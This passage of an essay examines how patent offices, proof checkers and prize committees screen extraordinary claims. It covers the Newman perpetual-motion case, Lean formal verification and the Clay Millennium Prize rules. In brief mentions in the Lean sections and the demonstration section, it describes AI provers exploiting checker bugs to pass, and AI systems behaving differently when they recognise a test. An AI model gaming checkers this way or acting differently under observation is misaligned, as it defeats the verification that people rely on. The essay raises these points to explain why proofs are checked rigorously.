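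More expert witnesses would not have helped much. Before the test, one side had measurements by people who wanted the machine to work, and the other had physicists' reasons why it could not. The two sides also disagreed on what to count as output, because Hastings counted heat and the spikes as well as useful work. The Bureau's plan defined what counted as input and output before anybody knew the result. Its staff had suitable instruments and had taken on the job reluctantly, and the judge found that they had no stake in the case.

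In February 1988 the judge ruled against Newman under both sections of the statute. The judge wrote that the evidence might suggest batteries lasted longer in Newman's machine than in some others, but that he had not applied for a patent on that. He had claimed that the machine put out more energy than it took in, and the Bureau had measured both quantities.

The judge also held Newman's conduct against him. Newman had secured the right to attend the tests, but in three months he never went or sent anyone. He criticised the grounding and the filters only after seeing the results, though he had grounded the machine himself. The judge inferred that Newman had known he would fail.

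An office should be careful about treating an inventor's refusal to allow tests as evidence against the invention. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said Newman had always been unwilling to let outsiders test his machine. But in the 1986 appeal, Newman stated that he had offered it to the first examiner, who refused, and that a patent office lawyer had declined to look at it while in Mississippi. An honest inventor might well have refused the terms of June 1985. The better evidence against Newman is that he ignored the tests after the appeal court had improved those terms.

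Newman appealed without a lawyer, arguing that Schuyler's findings should have stood and that the tests were unfair. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the judgment on 5 July 1989. Examiners now cite the case for the rule that an invention must work to be useful. A list of decisions citing *Newman v. Quigg* shows that a patent board later relied on the trial opinion in shifting the burden of proof to another applicant.

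The dispute lasted almost nine years, and the measurements took about three months. If the first examiner had agreed on a fair test with Newman in 1981, both sides could have avoided most of the litigation.

### Patents that passed anyway

In March 2002 the USPTO granted a patent on a "motionless electromagnetic generator" to Thomas Bearden and four co-inventors. The device consists of a permanent magnet, a magnetic core and several coils. According to the patent, it can power itself and an external load. The inventors deny that this is perpetual motion. They believe the energy comes from the magnet, which they compare to the fuel rods of a nuclear reactor, but a permanent magnet stores very little energy and cannot supply a load indefinitely. Three months later, the board of the American Physical Society warned that claims of perpetual-motion machines and unlimited free energy were becoming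 more common.

The examining rules may explain how such a patent gets through. Its claims mostly describe construction, and a magnet with coils will produce a current if somebody supplies power to it. An examiner who accepts one credible use has no duty to make the inventors remove their mistaken physics. A search for the words "perpetual motion" would have found only the inventors' denial. To catch the problem, an examiner had to ask where the device would get the energy to power an external load for a month.

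Salvatore Pais, an aerospace engineer employed by the US Navy, applied for patents on devices including a craft that would reduce its own inertia and a generator of high-frequency gravitational waves. The examiner at first rejected the application for the craft, partly because it would need extraordinarily strong electromagnetic fields. James Sheehy, a senior Navy technologist, then wrote to the patent office in support of the application and warned that China was already investing in the area. The office granted the patent in December 2018 and another for the wave generator in 2019. The Navy spent about $508,000 testing Pais's underlying idea and could not confirm the effect he predicted.

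The rules allowed Sheehy's letter, since applicants can answer a rejection with an expert's declaration. The USPTO tells examiners to accept a qualified expert's opinion if nobody questions the facts behind it. Here the fact in question was whether the effect existed, and a letter could not establish that. The letter may not have been the only reason for the grant, but it is uncomfortable that the office granted a Navy engineer's patent without seeing a working machine when it had demanded one from Newman, an inventor in Mississippi.

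These mistakes matter because people treat a patent as an endorsement. Kramer cites *Estep v. United States*, a criminal case about a scheme to sell shares in a company supposedly about to market a fuelless, self-powered motor. A patent would have made that motor easier to sell.

### The secret warning system

From 1994 the USPTO also ran an internal programme called the Sensitive Application Warning System. Examiners reported applications on certain subjects to their superiors, who could review them further before the office granted a patent. One internal list included perpetual motion, anti-gravity devices and room-temperature superconductors, as well as inventions of "pioneering" scope and those likely to attract unwanted media coverage. The office did not tell applicants that it had flagged their applications.

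The programme became widely known in late 2014, after patent lawyers obtained documents about it through freedom-of-information requests. The office ended it in March 2015, saying that staff had used it little and its benefit had been minimal.

A second opinion on an unusual application is sensible, and an office does not have to publish every conversation between an examiner and a supervisor. But applicants could not correct a mistaken flag they did not know about, or tell whether a long delay came from ordinary backlog or from a supervisor who was reluctant to approve the patent. Flagging pioneering inventions is particularly bad for screening because it delays the most valuable sound claims along with claims of perpetual motion. Flagging applications for media coverage protects the office from embarrassment, which has little to do with whether an invention works.

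Secrecy also conflicts with the office's normal practice. The USPTO requires examiners to answer the substance of an applicant's arguments and to explain their actions clearly so that each application has a complete file. An office could keep the second review while telling the applicant that it is happening, why, and when it will end.

The programme also did not reliably stop bad patents. The office granted the patent on the motionless generator eight years after the programme began. Either nobody flagged that application for extra review or the review did not help, and it is unclear which.

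### What a demonstration can settle

Newman's claim was unusually easy to test by demonstration. He said a particular machine produced more energy than it consumed. The machine existed, and the Bureau could measure its energy input and output in a few months. It would have been much harder to test a claim about an effect that appears once a year or that only its discoverer can recognise.

Even a simple effect can look convincing when the claimant chooses the test conditions. A dim fluorescent tube was a poor measure of output, but it could easily have impressed a visitor. The tester should therefore choose the instruments and loads, after asking the claimant where the effect should appear and what result would count as failure. The claimant should be able to object to the plan beforehand and watch the test.

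A demonstration is much weaker evidence that something will *always* happen than that it can happen. One machine with an efficiency above 100% and no hidden power source would have shown that such machines are possible, but one safe landing does not show that an aircraft will never crash. Good behaviour by an AI system under test is even weaker evidence, because the system may recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere.

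Requiring a model can also exclude inventors who have sound designs but cannot afford to build them. US patent law avoids a similar problem in medicine by accepting that laboratory tests can be enough to show that a drug is useful. Requiring large trials in patients would prevent many companies from patenting promising treatments. Limiting the model requirement to perpetual motion excludes few inventors with sound designs, since almost none of those designs contradict thermodynamics. Extending it to every surprising invention would exclude many more.

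A failed test refutes only the version tested. Hebner and his colleagues tested one machine, and Newman could have returned with another that had a longer coil. The Bureau's director wrote that he could think of no way to build a device that would violate conservation of energy or the second law. This is a good reason to refuse a second test unless the inventor can explain what has changed and pay for the measurements. If a claim contradicts no established law, the office has less reason to refuse another test, and it should decide before the first one how many attempts it will allow.

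## Checking a proof by computer

One working machine can show that something is possible, but most mathematical claims are about every case, so settling them takes a proof. If the author writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step using software called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular proof assistant, and Rocq (formerly Coq) is an older alternative.

### The Kepler conjecture

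Thomas Hales turned to proof assistants because human referees could not finish checking his proof of the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with computer calculations too long to repeat by hand. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years they were 99% certain that it was right but could not certify all of it, and the journal published it anyway.

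Hales meanwhile led a project to rewrite the whole proof, including the calculations, so that proof assistants could check it. The team finished in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that this took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines of code. The conjecture was true and the proof was essentially sound, so a journal that insisted on certainty from its referees would have wrongly rejected it.

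### Statement, proof and kernel

A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement of the theorem, and a proof. A comparatively small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. Authors rarely write out all these small steps themselves, and instead use commands that search for them automatically. The software behind those commands has bugs, but the kernel should reject any wrong step it produces.

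Anyone formalizing a proof can also build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

A screener who receives a proof in this form doesn't need to trust the author, read every line or even understand the argument, but some work remains. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the claim? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does the code prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

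### Auditing the statement

The claimant in the comments on *P v NP Papers Galore* whose main theorem was just "True" had used Rocq. The theorem was named "P_not_equal_NP", but the name has no effect on what is proved. The proof was the single command "trivial", which Rocq could correctly accept because "True" holds by definition.

The reader who spotted this also objected to the written paper, but soon had to correct that objection because it relied on a theorem that did not apply. The objection to the Rocq file needed no correction, and anyone could confirm it by reading one line. The author replied that the full formal proof was stored elsewhere. Another commenter suggested asking somebody else to formalise the statement that P ≠ NP, and then proving that version.

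In a statement audit, a person checks that the theorem the computer verified is the theorem claimed. This can be hard because a wrong statement can look right. Buzzard gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm because nobody could prove the statement, but mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous.

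In January 2026, Lean users found several errors in a public formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem after Freeman (2026), in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, asked a Lean forum about Budden's claim to have solved it. Budden had not released a working proof, but he said he was using that statement. Tomas Skrivan noticed that it let a prover choose the region where the equations had to hold, including an empty region, where they hold trivially. Mirek Olšák then used about a dozen lines of Lean to prove the formal claim that solutions never break down. In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that solutions of the real equations can break down. An office should therefore audit the target statements it takes from public collections as well as those that claimants write.

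Sometimes the Lean code states a theorem correctly, but not the paper's main theorem. Buzzard reports on Xena that 290 of the results OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and that for about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

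An audit takes longest when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right, since a wrong definition could easily have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But the proof would not reveal a wrong definition that made the theorem easier to prove.

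### Added axioms and bugs in the checker

Lean lets authors add axioms, which it accepts without proof. Someone who adds P ≠ NP as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. Authors can also skip a proof with the command "sorry", which Lean treats as an axiom. Another command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The Lean community's public checklist for claimants, *Did you prove it?*, accepts only Lean's three standard axioms. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) does not rule out an extra axiom for an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he warns that each one "makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

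An author can also redefine addition or the natural numbers, so that a familiar-looking statement means something else. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the tool Comparator for high-stakes cases. Someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate "challenge file". Comparator then builds the submitted code in a sandbox, which should stop malicious code from harming the computer, and checks whether the code proves the statement in the challenge file.

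The manual recommends treating AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. Training rewards an AI model for code that passes the checker, even if it passes by exploiting a flaw in the checker. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss recalls that some proofs in a 2025 paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean, were invalid. A bug in an old version of Lean had let unfinished steps pass without a warning, but listing the axioms would have exposed them.

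The kernel can have bugs too, and AI agents are good at finding them. After two investigations of kernel bugs in August 2026, Lean's developers added four more kernels to the software, as Lean's creator describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, which guards against bugs in Lean's compiler. A false proof would have to get past all the kernels, which is much less likely if different people wrote them.

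### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note and no conventional paper. Claude had also written a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'" (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026). *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes him as a serious number theorist and a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows. His standing probably brought volunteers sooner, but the checks did not depend on it.

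Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the code independently the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records each check with its logs so that others can repeat it. Dozens of people then compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. The table lists the four questions Buzzard had published eight days before the release, alongside the results.

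| Question | Example of a failure | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the claim? | A theorem named "P_not_equal_NP" states only "True" | Mathlib already had a statement that experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | The claimant never ran the file | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| Does the code prove exactly that statement? | The code redefines addition | Two independent tools found an exact match |
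| Does the proof avoid bugs in the kernel? | A bug lets a false step pass | Lean's own kernel and several independent ones accepted the proof |

The statement audit was easy because Mathlib's version is a single line that relies on well-tested definitions. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and gives another. The statement is that if the function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist can compare this with a textbook in minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

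Some checks did not pass at the first attempt. The kernel lean4lean reached its default limit on computation steps in five of the files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process one type of definition in the proof, but a newer version of con-leche accepted everything in just over three minutes. An office that automates these checks should distinguish a checker that found an error from one that could not finish.

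On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the announcement. They wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

AI was involved in the checking as well as the proof. Claude had written con-leche under close human supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Shared mistakes would have been a real concern if these had been the only checks, but kernels with other origins also accepted the proof, including lean4lean, which the computer scientist Mario Carneiro was already developing in May 2025.

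On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version passed all six kernels. Its statements were identical to the original's, so nobody had to audit them again.

Because Alpöge's proof could be checked in Lean, it left much less room for dispute than another claimed proof posted on 20 November. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, released a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, claimed to prove a generalised version of the hypothesis. Another mathematician had already been reading it for months. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to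 find problems in the draft. Experts still had to judge those reports, and Masullo might be able to repair the draft.

### A checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

Many claimants will send both a written proof and a Lean file, but a successful check of the Lean file does not show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so the theorem passed although the written proof was wrong.

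They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. The written paper bounds k derivatives of one function using k + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses k + 5, which is a weaker result. Bastounis and his colleagues say that the Lean code therefore doesn't verify the written proof, though they don't claim the proof is wrong. They recommend that written proofs with Lean versions still go through normal peer review.

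If an AI model corrects a claimant's mistake without flagging it while translating the proof, this is a serious problem for a journal, because its readers will rely on the written argument and its intermediate results. It matters less to an office that screens claims for truth, because the theorem is still true.

Bastounis and colleagues also show that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program. The result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from auditing one short statement, but it is a good reason not to leave the audit to software.

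Others object that a proof nobody can follow is hardly a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. Buzzard, whose questions guided the checking, has similarly said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of AI models. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

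Like DeMillo and Lipton's objection, this is a weak argument against using proof assistants for screening, because knowing that a theorem is true is a good reason to spend months understanding it.

### What it asks of outsiders

Of the checks described so far, a formal proof is the fairest to outsiders, because the kernel has no information about who wrote it. A claimant doesn't need a sponsor's letter, an endorsement or good English. Rute recalls that twice in his short career as a mathematician, complete outsiders proved theorems close to his field. Mathematicians refereed both proofs even though they were unreadable, and he thinks it helped that the theorems were obscure. Famous problems attract too many claims for referees to be that patient, so an outsider who has solved one has more to gain from a formal proof.

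Until recently, checking a proof by computer took too much work for most outsiders. Very few could have spent 20 work-years on a proof, as Hales's team did, or learned Lean well enough to try. AI tools changed this quickly. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem with an AI system, but people had to step in whenever it got stuck. A year later Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its AI had generated in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

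Computing power can still be an obstacle. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most proofs are far smaller. An office could also run the final check itself, so claimants would need only enough computing power to write the proof.

A bigger problem is that claimants may believe their proof is finished because of an AI model's output. In December 2025 Rute wrote that cranks usually could not get their Lean code to compile. Buzzard doubted that better guidance would help, because these claimants would not read it and would trust their chatbot instead. In the same discussion Elliot Glazer proposed a website where anyone could submit a proof of a famous conjecture and get either congratulations or the first thing wrong with the submission. This would give outsiders a quick, specific answer without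 using an expert's time.

An office could run a service like this with Comparator. Experts would audit one challenge file for each famous problem, and every claimant would have to prove the exact statement in that file. In the invented office described earlier, 6 of the 10 machine-checked proofs failed because they proved the wrong theorem. Comparator would have rejected all six automatically. Experts would also do the statement audit, which is most of the work, once per problem instead of once per claim, so even ten times as many submissions would mostly require more computing time. The people running the checks wouldn't have to be specialists. McBurnett checked all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release for internal consistency and says he did not understand any of them.

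However, the office should not require a formal proof. Wiles repaired his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, and for three decades afterwards nobody had a complete formal version. A sound proof may depend on fields that Mathlib barely covers, or its author may not have access to good AI tools. A formal version that fails to compile also doesn't refute the original proof, since the error may be in the translation. The office should review claims with formal proofs faster and put other claims through the ordinary checks.

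### Claims that have no formal statement

A computer can check a proof only if the claim is stated formally, which is fairly easy for P versus NP or the Kepler conjecture and laborious for the Hodge conjecture. Timothy Chow, another participant in Rute's discussion, points out that well-known conjectures are manageable because many people can agree on one formal statement. For an ordinary lemma in a preprint, an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version matches the text.

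A further difficulty with claims about the physical world is that a proof checker can't test whether their assumptions are true. Joseph Newman could have written a formal proof that his machine produced more energy than it consumed, using a mathematical model that included his gyroscopic particles. Lean would have confirmed that the conclusion followed from the assumptions, but someone would still have had to measure the machine to find out whether the assumptions were true. Someone would likewise have to check the assumptions of a theorem about alignment against the AI system it is supposed to describe.

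## Waiting for general acceptance: prize committees

A prize committee can avoid nearly all of this checking by waiting for other people to do it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, works this way. In 2000 it offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, including P versus NP, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, dated 26 September 2018, sets out how it decides whether a solution has earned the prize.

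### The Institute's rules

Authors cannot send the Institute a solution. Its staff watch what mathematicians are discussing, and a solution has to meet four conditions before the Institute pays anybody:

1. A "qualifying outlet" has published it. This normally means a refereed journal of worldwide repute, with named editors, at least one of whom knows the field well enough to choose a suitable referee.
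2. At least two years have passed since publication, and the solution has survived rigorous examination in that time.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The Institute judges this from independent articles and books, conferences, awards and anything else it considers relevant.
4. The Institute has decided that the solution merits detailed consideration, and a special committee has examined it. The committee has at least three members, of whom at least two are experts in the area.

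The expensive step comes last, in line with the cost rule. By the time the committee meets, the solution is very probably right, so the Institute spends almost nothing on unsound claims. Referees and volunteers elsewhere spend their time checking claims instead. That seems fair enough, since mathematicians would want to read a plausible proof of the Riemann hypothesis even without a prize.

The drawback of relying on journals is that their mistaken rejections can keep a correct proof from winning the prize. An outsider who cannot get the professor's letter that Mathematical Sciences Publishers requires can try another publisher, but if every reputable journal rejects the proof, the Institute will not normally award the prize for it. The later conditions don't correct this, because people seldom hold conferences on work that no journal would publish, or give awards for it.

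One clause lets the Institute relax its conditions for a qualifying outlet if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. This could help someone whose proof appeared only on a preprint server or as computer code. But outsiders cannot ask for such advice, because the Institute accepts neither submissions nor requests to recognise a solution's status.

The Institute also keeps its deliberations secret. Its records stay closed for fifty years unless both its board and its scientific advisers agree to release them, and the people whose work it evaluates have no right to an explanation. This protects advisers from the kind of correspondence d'Alembert gave up on, and it gives a disappointed author little to dispute. But an author the Institute passes over can't tell whether its advisers found an error, disputed the credit or never looked at the paper. The US patent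 office, by contrast, has to give reasons when it rejects an application. An office that rejects claims without giving reasons will find it hard to learn of its own mistakes.

### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

The Institute has awarded only one of the seven prizes, for the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that a finite three-dimensional space without an edge is essentially a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman, a Russian mathematician, posted his proof on arXiv in three parts between November 2002 and July 2003. He never submitted it to a journal.

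His papers were brief, and other mathematicians spent years writing out the details. *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？*, a Japanese explainer from 科学なるほど新聞, includes a timeline of this work. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott released notes as they checked the proof, finished them in 2006 and published them in a journal in 2008. John Morgan and Gang Tian published a book-length version in 2007. The Institute awarded the prize on 18 March 2010, more than seven years after Perelman's first paper.

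The rules at the time also normally required refereed publication, but the Institute's scientific advisers could accept another form. Without that exception, the Institute could not have rewarded a proof that everyone accepted but whose author refused to deal with journals. The Institute also helped to produce the acceptance it was waiting for by supporting work on the detailed write-ups and co-publishing Morgan and Tian's book.

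Perelman declined the money. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the Institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. Hamilton had developed the Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing a curved space, and Perelman's proof depends on it. Under the 2018 rules, the Institute must pay special attention to earlier insights on which a solution crucially depends, and may share the prize with whoever published them. Seven years of scrutiny of the mathematics did not settle whether the Institute should share it.

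### Can the field overlook a sound proof?

The rules ban submissions on the grounds that a plausible solution will be "effectively unmissable" to anyone who pays even modest attention. Two cases seem to support this. Perelman posted his papers without publicity, and specialists were soon working through them. On 1 December 2026, eleven days after Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk about it (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

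But both authors were already known to other mathematicians. Perelman had solved a well-known problem in geometry and turned down a European prize, and Alpöge was an established number theorist at a leading AI company. People read Alessandro Masullo's claimed proof after Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor, released it. These cases don't show what would happen to an equally good proof from an unknown author without such help.

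Famous mathematicians also get attention for bad proofs. In September 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the most celebrated mathematicians of his time, announced a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis at a conference in Heidelberg. The press covered it widely, and VICE raised the possibility that he had solved a million-dollar problem. Specialists did not accept the proof. The Institute's board adopted its current rules two days after the talk.

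Kurt Heegner's proof is the clearest evidence against the rule's premise. It settled a question that went back to Gauss, but mathematicians largely disregarded it for more than a decade. The Institute could reply that Heegner's paper had gaps and did not look plausible. That reply would make the premise nearly impossible to refute, since any proof that readers overlooked must have seemed implausible to them. Counting the famous successes doesn't test the premise either, because the count would leave out any sound proof that everyone still believes is wrong.

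A computer-checked proof is harder to dismiss because of who wrote it, since any reader can run the check. The premise is therefore more likely to hold now than in 2018 for proofs that come with Lean code, but probably less likely to hold for conventional manuscripts, because papers are arriving much faster than referees can read them.

### The statements of September and December 2026

OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports OpenAI's claim that the proof establishes statements C and D of the Institute's official description. The description asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements C and D say that smooth solutions can fail to exist, and the rules accept an answer in either direction. OpenAI also said it did not intend to claim the prize. The rules do not require a claim,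 so this does not prevent the Institute from making an award.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on 11 September, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". It promised updates but gave no timetable. Martin Bridson, the Institute's president, also used the phrase "deliberately unhurried" to the news agency AFP, in a report carried by eNCA (2026). The prize rules count the two-year wait from publication, so mathematicians can accept a solution during the wait. The AFP report incorrectly says that a solution must survive for two years after they accept it.

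Credit may be harder to settle than correctness here too. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. Under the rules, the Institute is to consider earlier insights of this kind. The rules also provide for awarding a prize to one person, or dividing it among several solvers or their heirs, and do not mention AI systems.

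The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, is about the Riemann hypothesis. It calls Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and says that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The word "required" is puzzling, because the 2018 rules require general acceptance and never mention understanding. The statement connects the two by saying that the rules' principles concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

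Much of the acceptance in this case came from the Lean and Mathlib communities, which certified the proof within a day because independent programs had checked every step, though hardly anyone could explain why it worked. The Institute could decide that this counts as general acceptance under the wording of its rules, but if it follows the wording of its statement, it will have to wait until people understand the proof. The rules leave their interpretation entirely to the Institute, so it can choose either reading.

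Some news coverage went further than the statement. Techkoll's headline, *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026), says the Institute demands human understanding, and the article lists another headline saying it won't pay until humans understand the proof. The statement defends understanding and an unhurried process, but it does not announce a decision to pay, to refuse or to wait for a particular date. According to 부산일보's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026), Bridson had told the BBC a few days earlier that the award was still under discussion.

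The two-year period has probably not begun. Alpöge announced the proof on his personal website (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*), not in a refereed journal. If a journal published the proof in January 2027, the Institute could make an award in January 2029 at the earliest. The clause on relaxed conditions would let the Institute count the Lean release as a publication, but shortening the two years would require a rule change, which the Institute also has the power to make.

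### Should recognition wait for understanding?

The case for waiting rests on the idea that the prize is meant to encourage understanding as well as proof. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces clarity and understanding: "Not theorems, by themselves." The Clay Mathematics Institute's interest in understanding long predates the AI solutions. Its description of the Navier-Stokes problem, *Navier-Stokes Equation*, says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". By that standard the recent solutions are incomplete. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that mathematicians had learned little from OpenAI's proof. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, was glad to hear that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved but regretted that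 no human fully understood the proof.

Awarding a prize early, to whoever first announces a proof, could also discourage others from spending years making it intelligible. Bessis describes announcing a theorem on the last slide of a conference talk without writing out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it up, but later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's incentive to do so.

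However, withholding the prize doesn't reward those people either. The rules allow the Institute to share a prize with people who did earlier work, but they don't mention people who explain a proof afterwards. The solver would have to wait while others did that work unpaid, and would then collect the money for it. A separate award for exposition would be a more direct incentive.

Others put more weight on the result itself. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both together. Knowing for certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true would add a lot to that knowledge, because many theorems assume it. The Institute is also the best-known judge, so a long silence from it could make people think that experts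 doubt the proof. The threshold for "understanding" is unclear too, since the Institute has not said whether it would be enough for three specialists to understand the proof, or whether each of them would have to understand all of it.

The Institute could avoid much of this conflict by announcing separately that a proof is correct and that its author has won the prize. Mathematicians could then rely on the theorem at once, and the Institute could take as long as it liked to consider how well the proof is understood and who deserves credit. Waiting is defensible for a prize because little depends on when the money arrives.

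### The Wolfskehl Prize and Landau's form

The Institute had good reason to refuse direct submissions. Paul Wolfskehl, a German banker's son who had studied mathematics, died in 1906 and left 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen administered the prize and announced it in 1908, with conditions that resembled the Institute's. The Society would consider only printed work, and it would wait at least two years after publication so that mathematicians in Germany and abroad could give their opinions.

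Here, however, authors could send in their work, and many ignored the rule about printing. The Society registered 621 attempts in the first year alone. Giving each one the 4-hour screen from the worked example would have taken about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. No complete count exists, but historians commonly put the total at more than 5,000. Every attempt before Andrew Wiles's proof was wrong.

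Edmund Landau, who became a professor at Göttingen in 1909, is said to have dealt with them by printing a form with thanks for the manuscript and blanks for the page and line of the first mistake. Landau gave the manuscripts to students, who filled in the blanks. The form took less work than a letter and did not invite a discussion, but it still gave the author a specific reason, which the Clay Institute does not promise to do. However, a student still had to find the first wrong line, which can take far longer than showing that an argument proves too much. Authors could also correct that line and send the manuscript back, as Ancelot did in Paris.

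Göttingen later sorted the manuscripts before checking them for mistakes. An assistant named F. Schlichting described the process in a 1974 letter, which the mathematician Paulo Ribenboim published. He explained that the academy's secretary sent complete nonsense straight back and passed on anything that looked like mathematics. Schlichting then looked for the mistakes and answered three or four letters a month. By then the files filled about three metres of shelf. He described most of the attempts as elementary but sometimes very hard to follow, so even a weak manuscript could take a lot of his time.

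Wiles received the prize in June 1997, just over two years after his proof appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics*. The academy could have made the same award by following the news, without reading any submissions. Nine decades of accepting direct submissions therefore produced no winner that the Clay Institute's method would have missed. Thousands of amateurs did get an answer, which may have been worth something, but replying to them took a lot of assistants' time.

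### John Harrison and the Board of Longitude

Waiting for experts to agree works badly if they prefer a rival method. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea. To earn the full reward, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies and be "practicable and useful". The commissioners Parliament appointed to judge the claims, later known as the Board of Longitude, included naval officers, politicians and professors of astronomy and mathematics.

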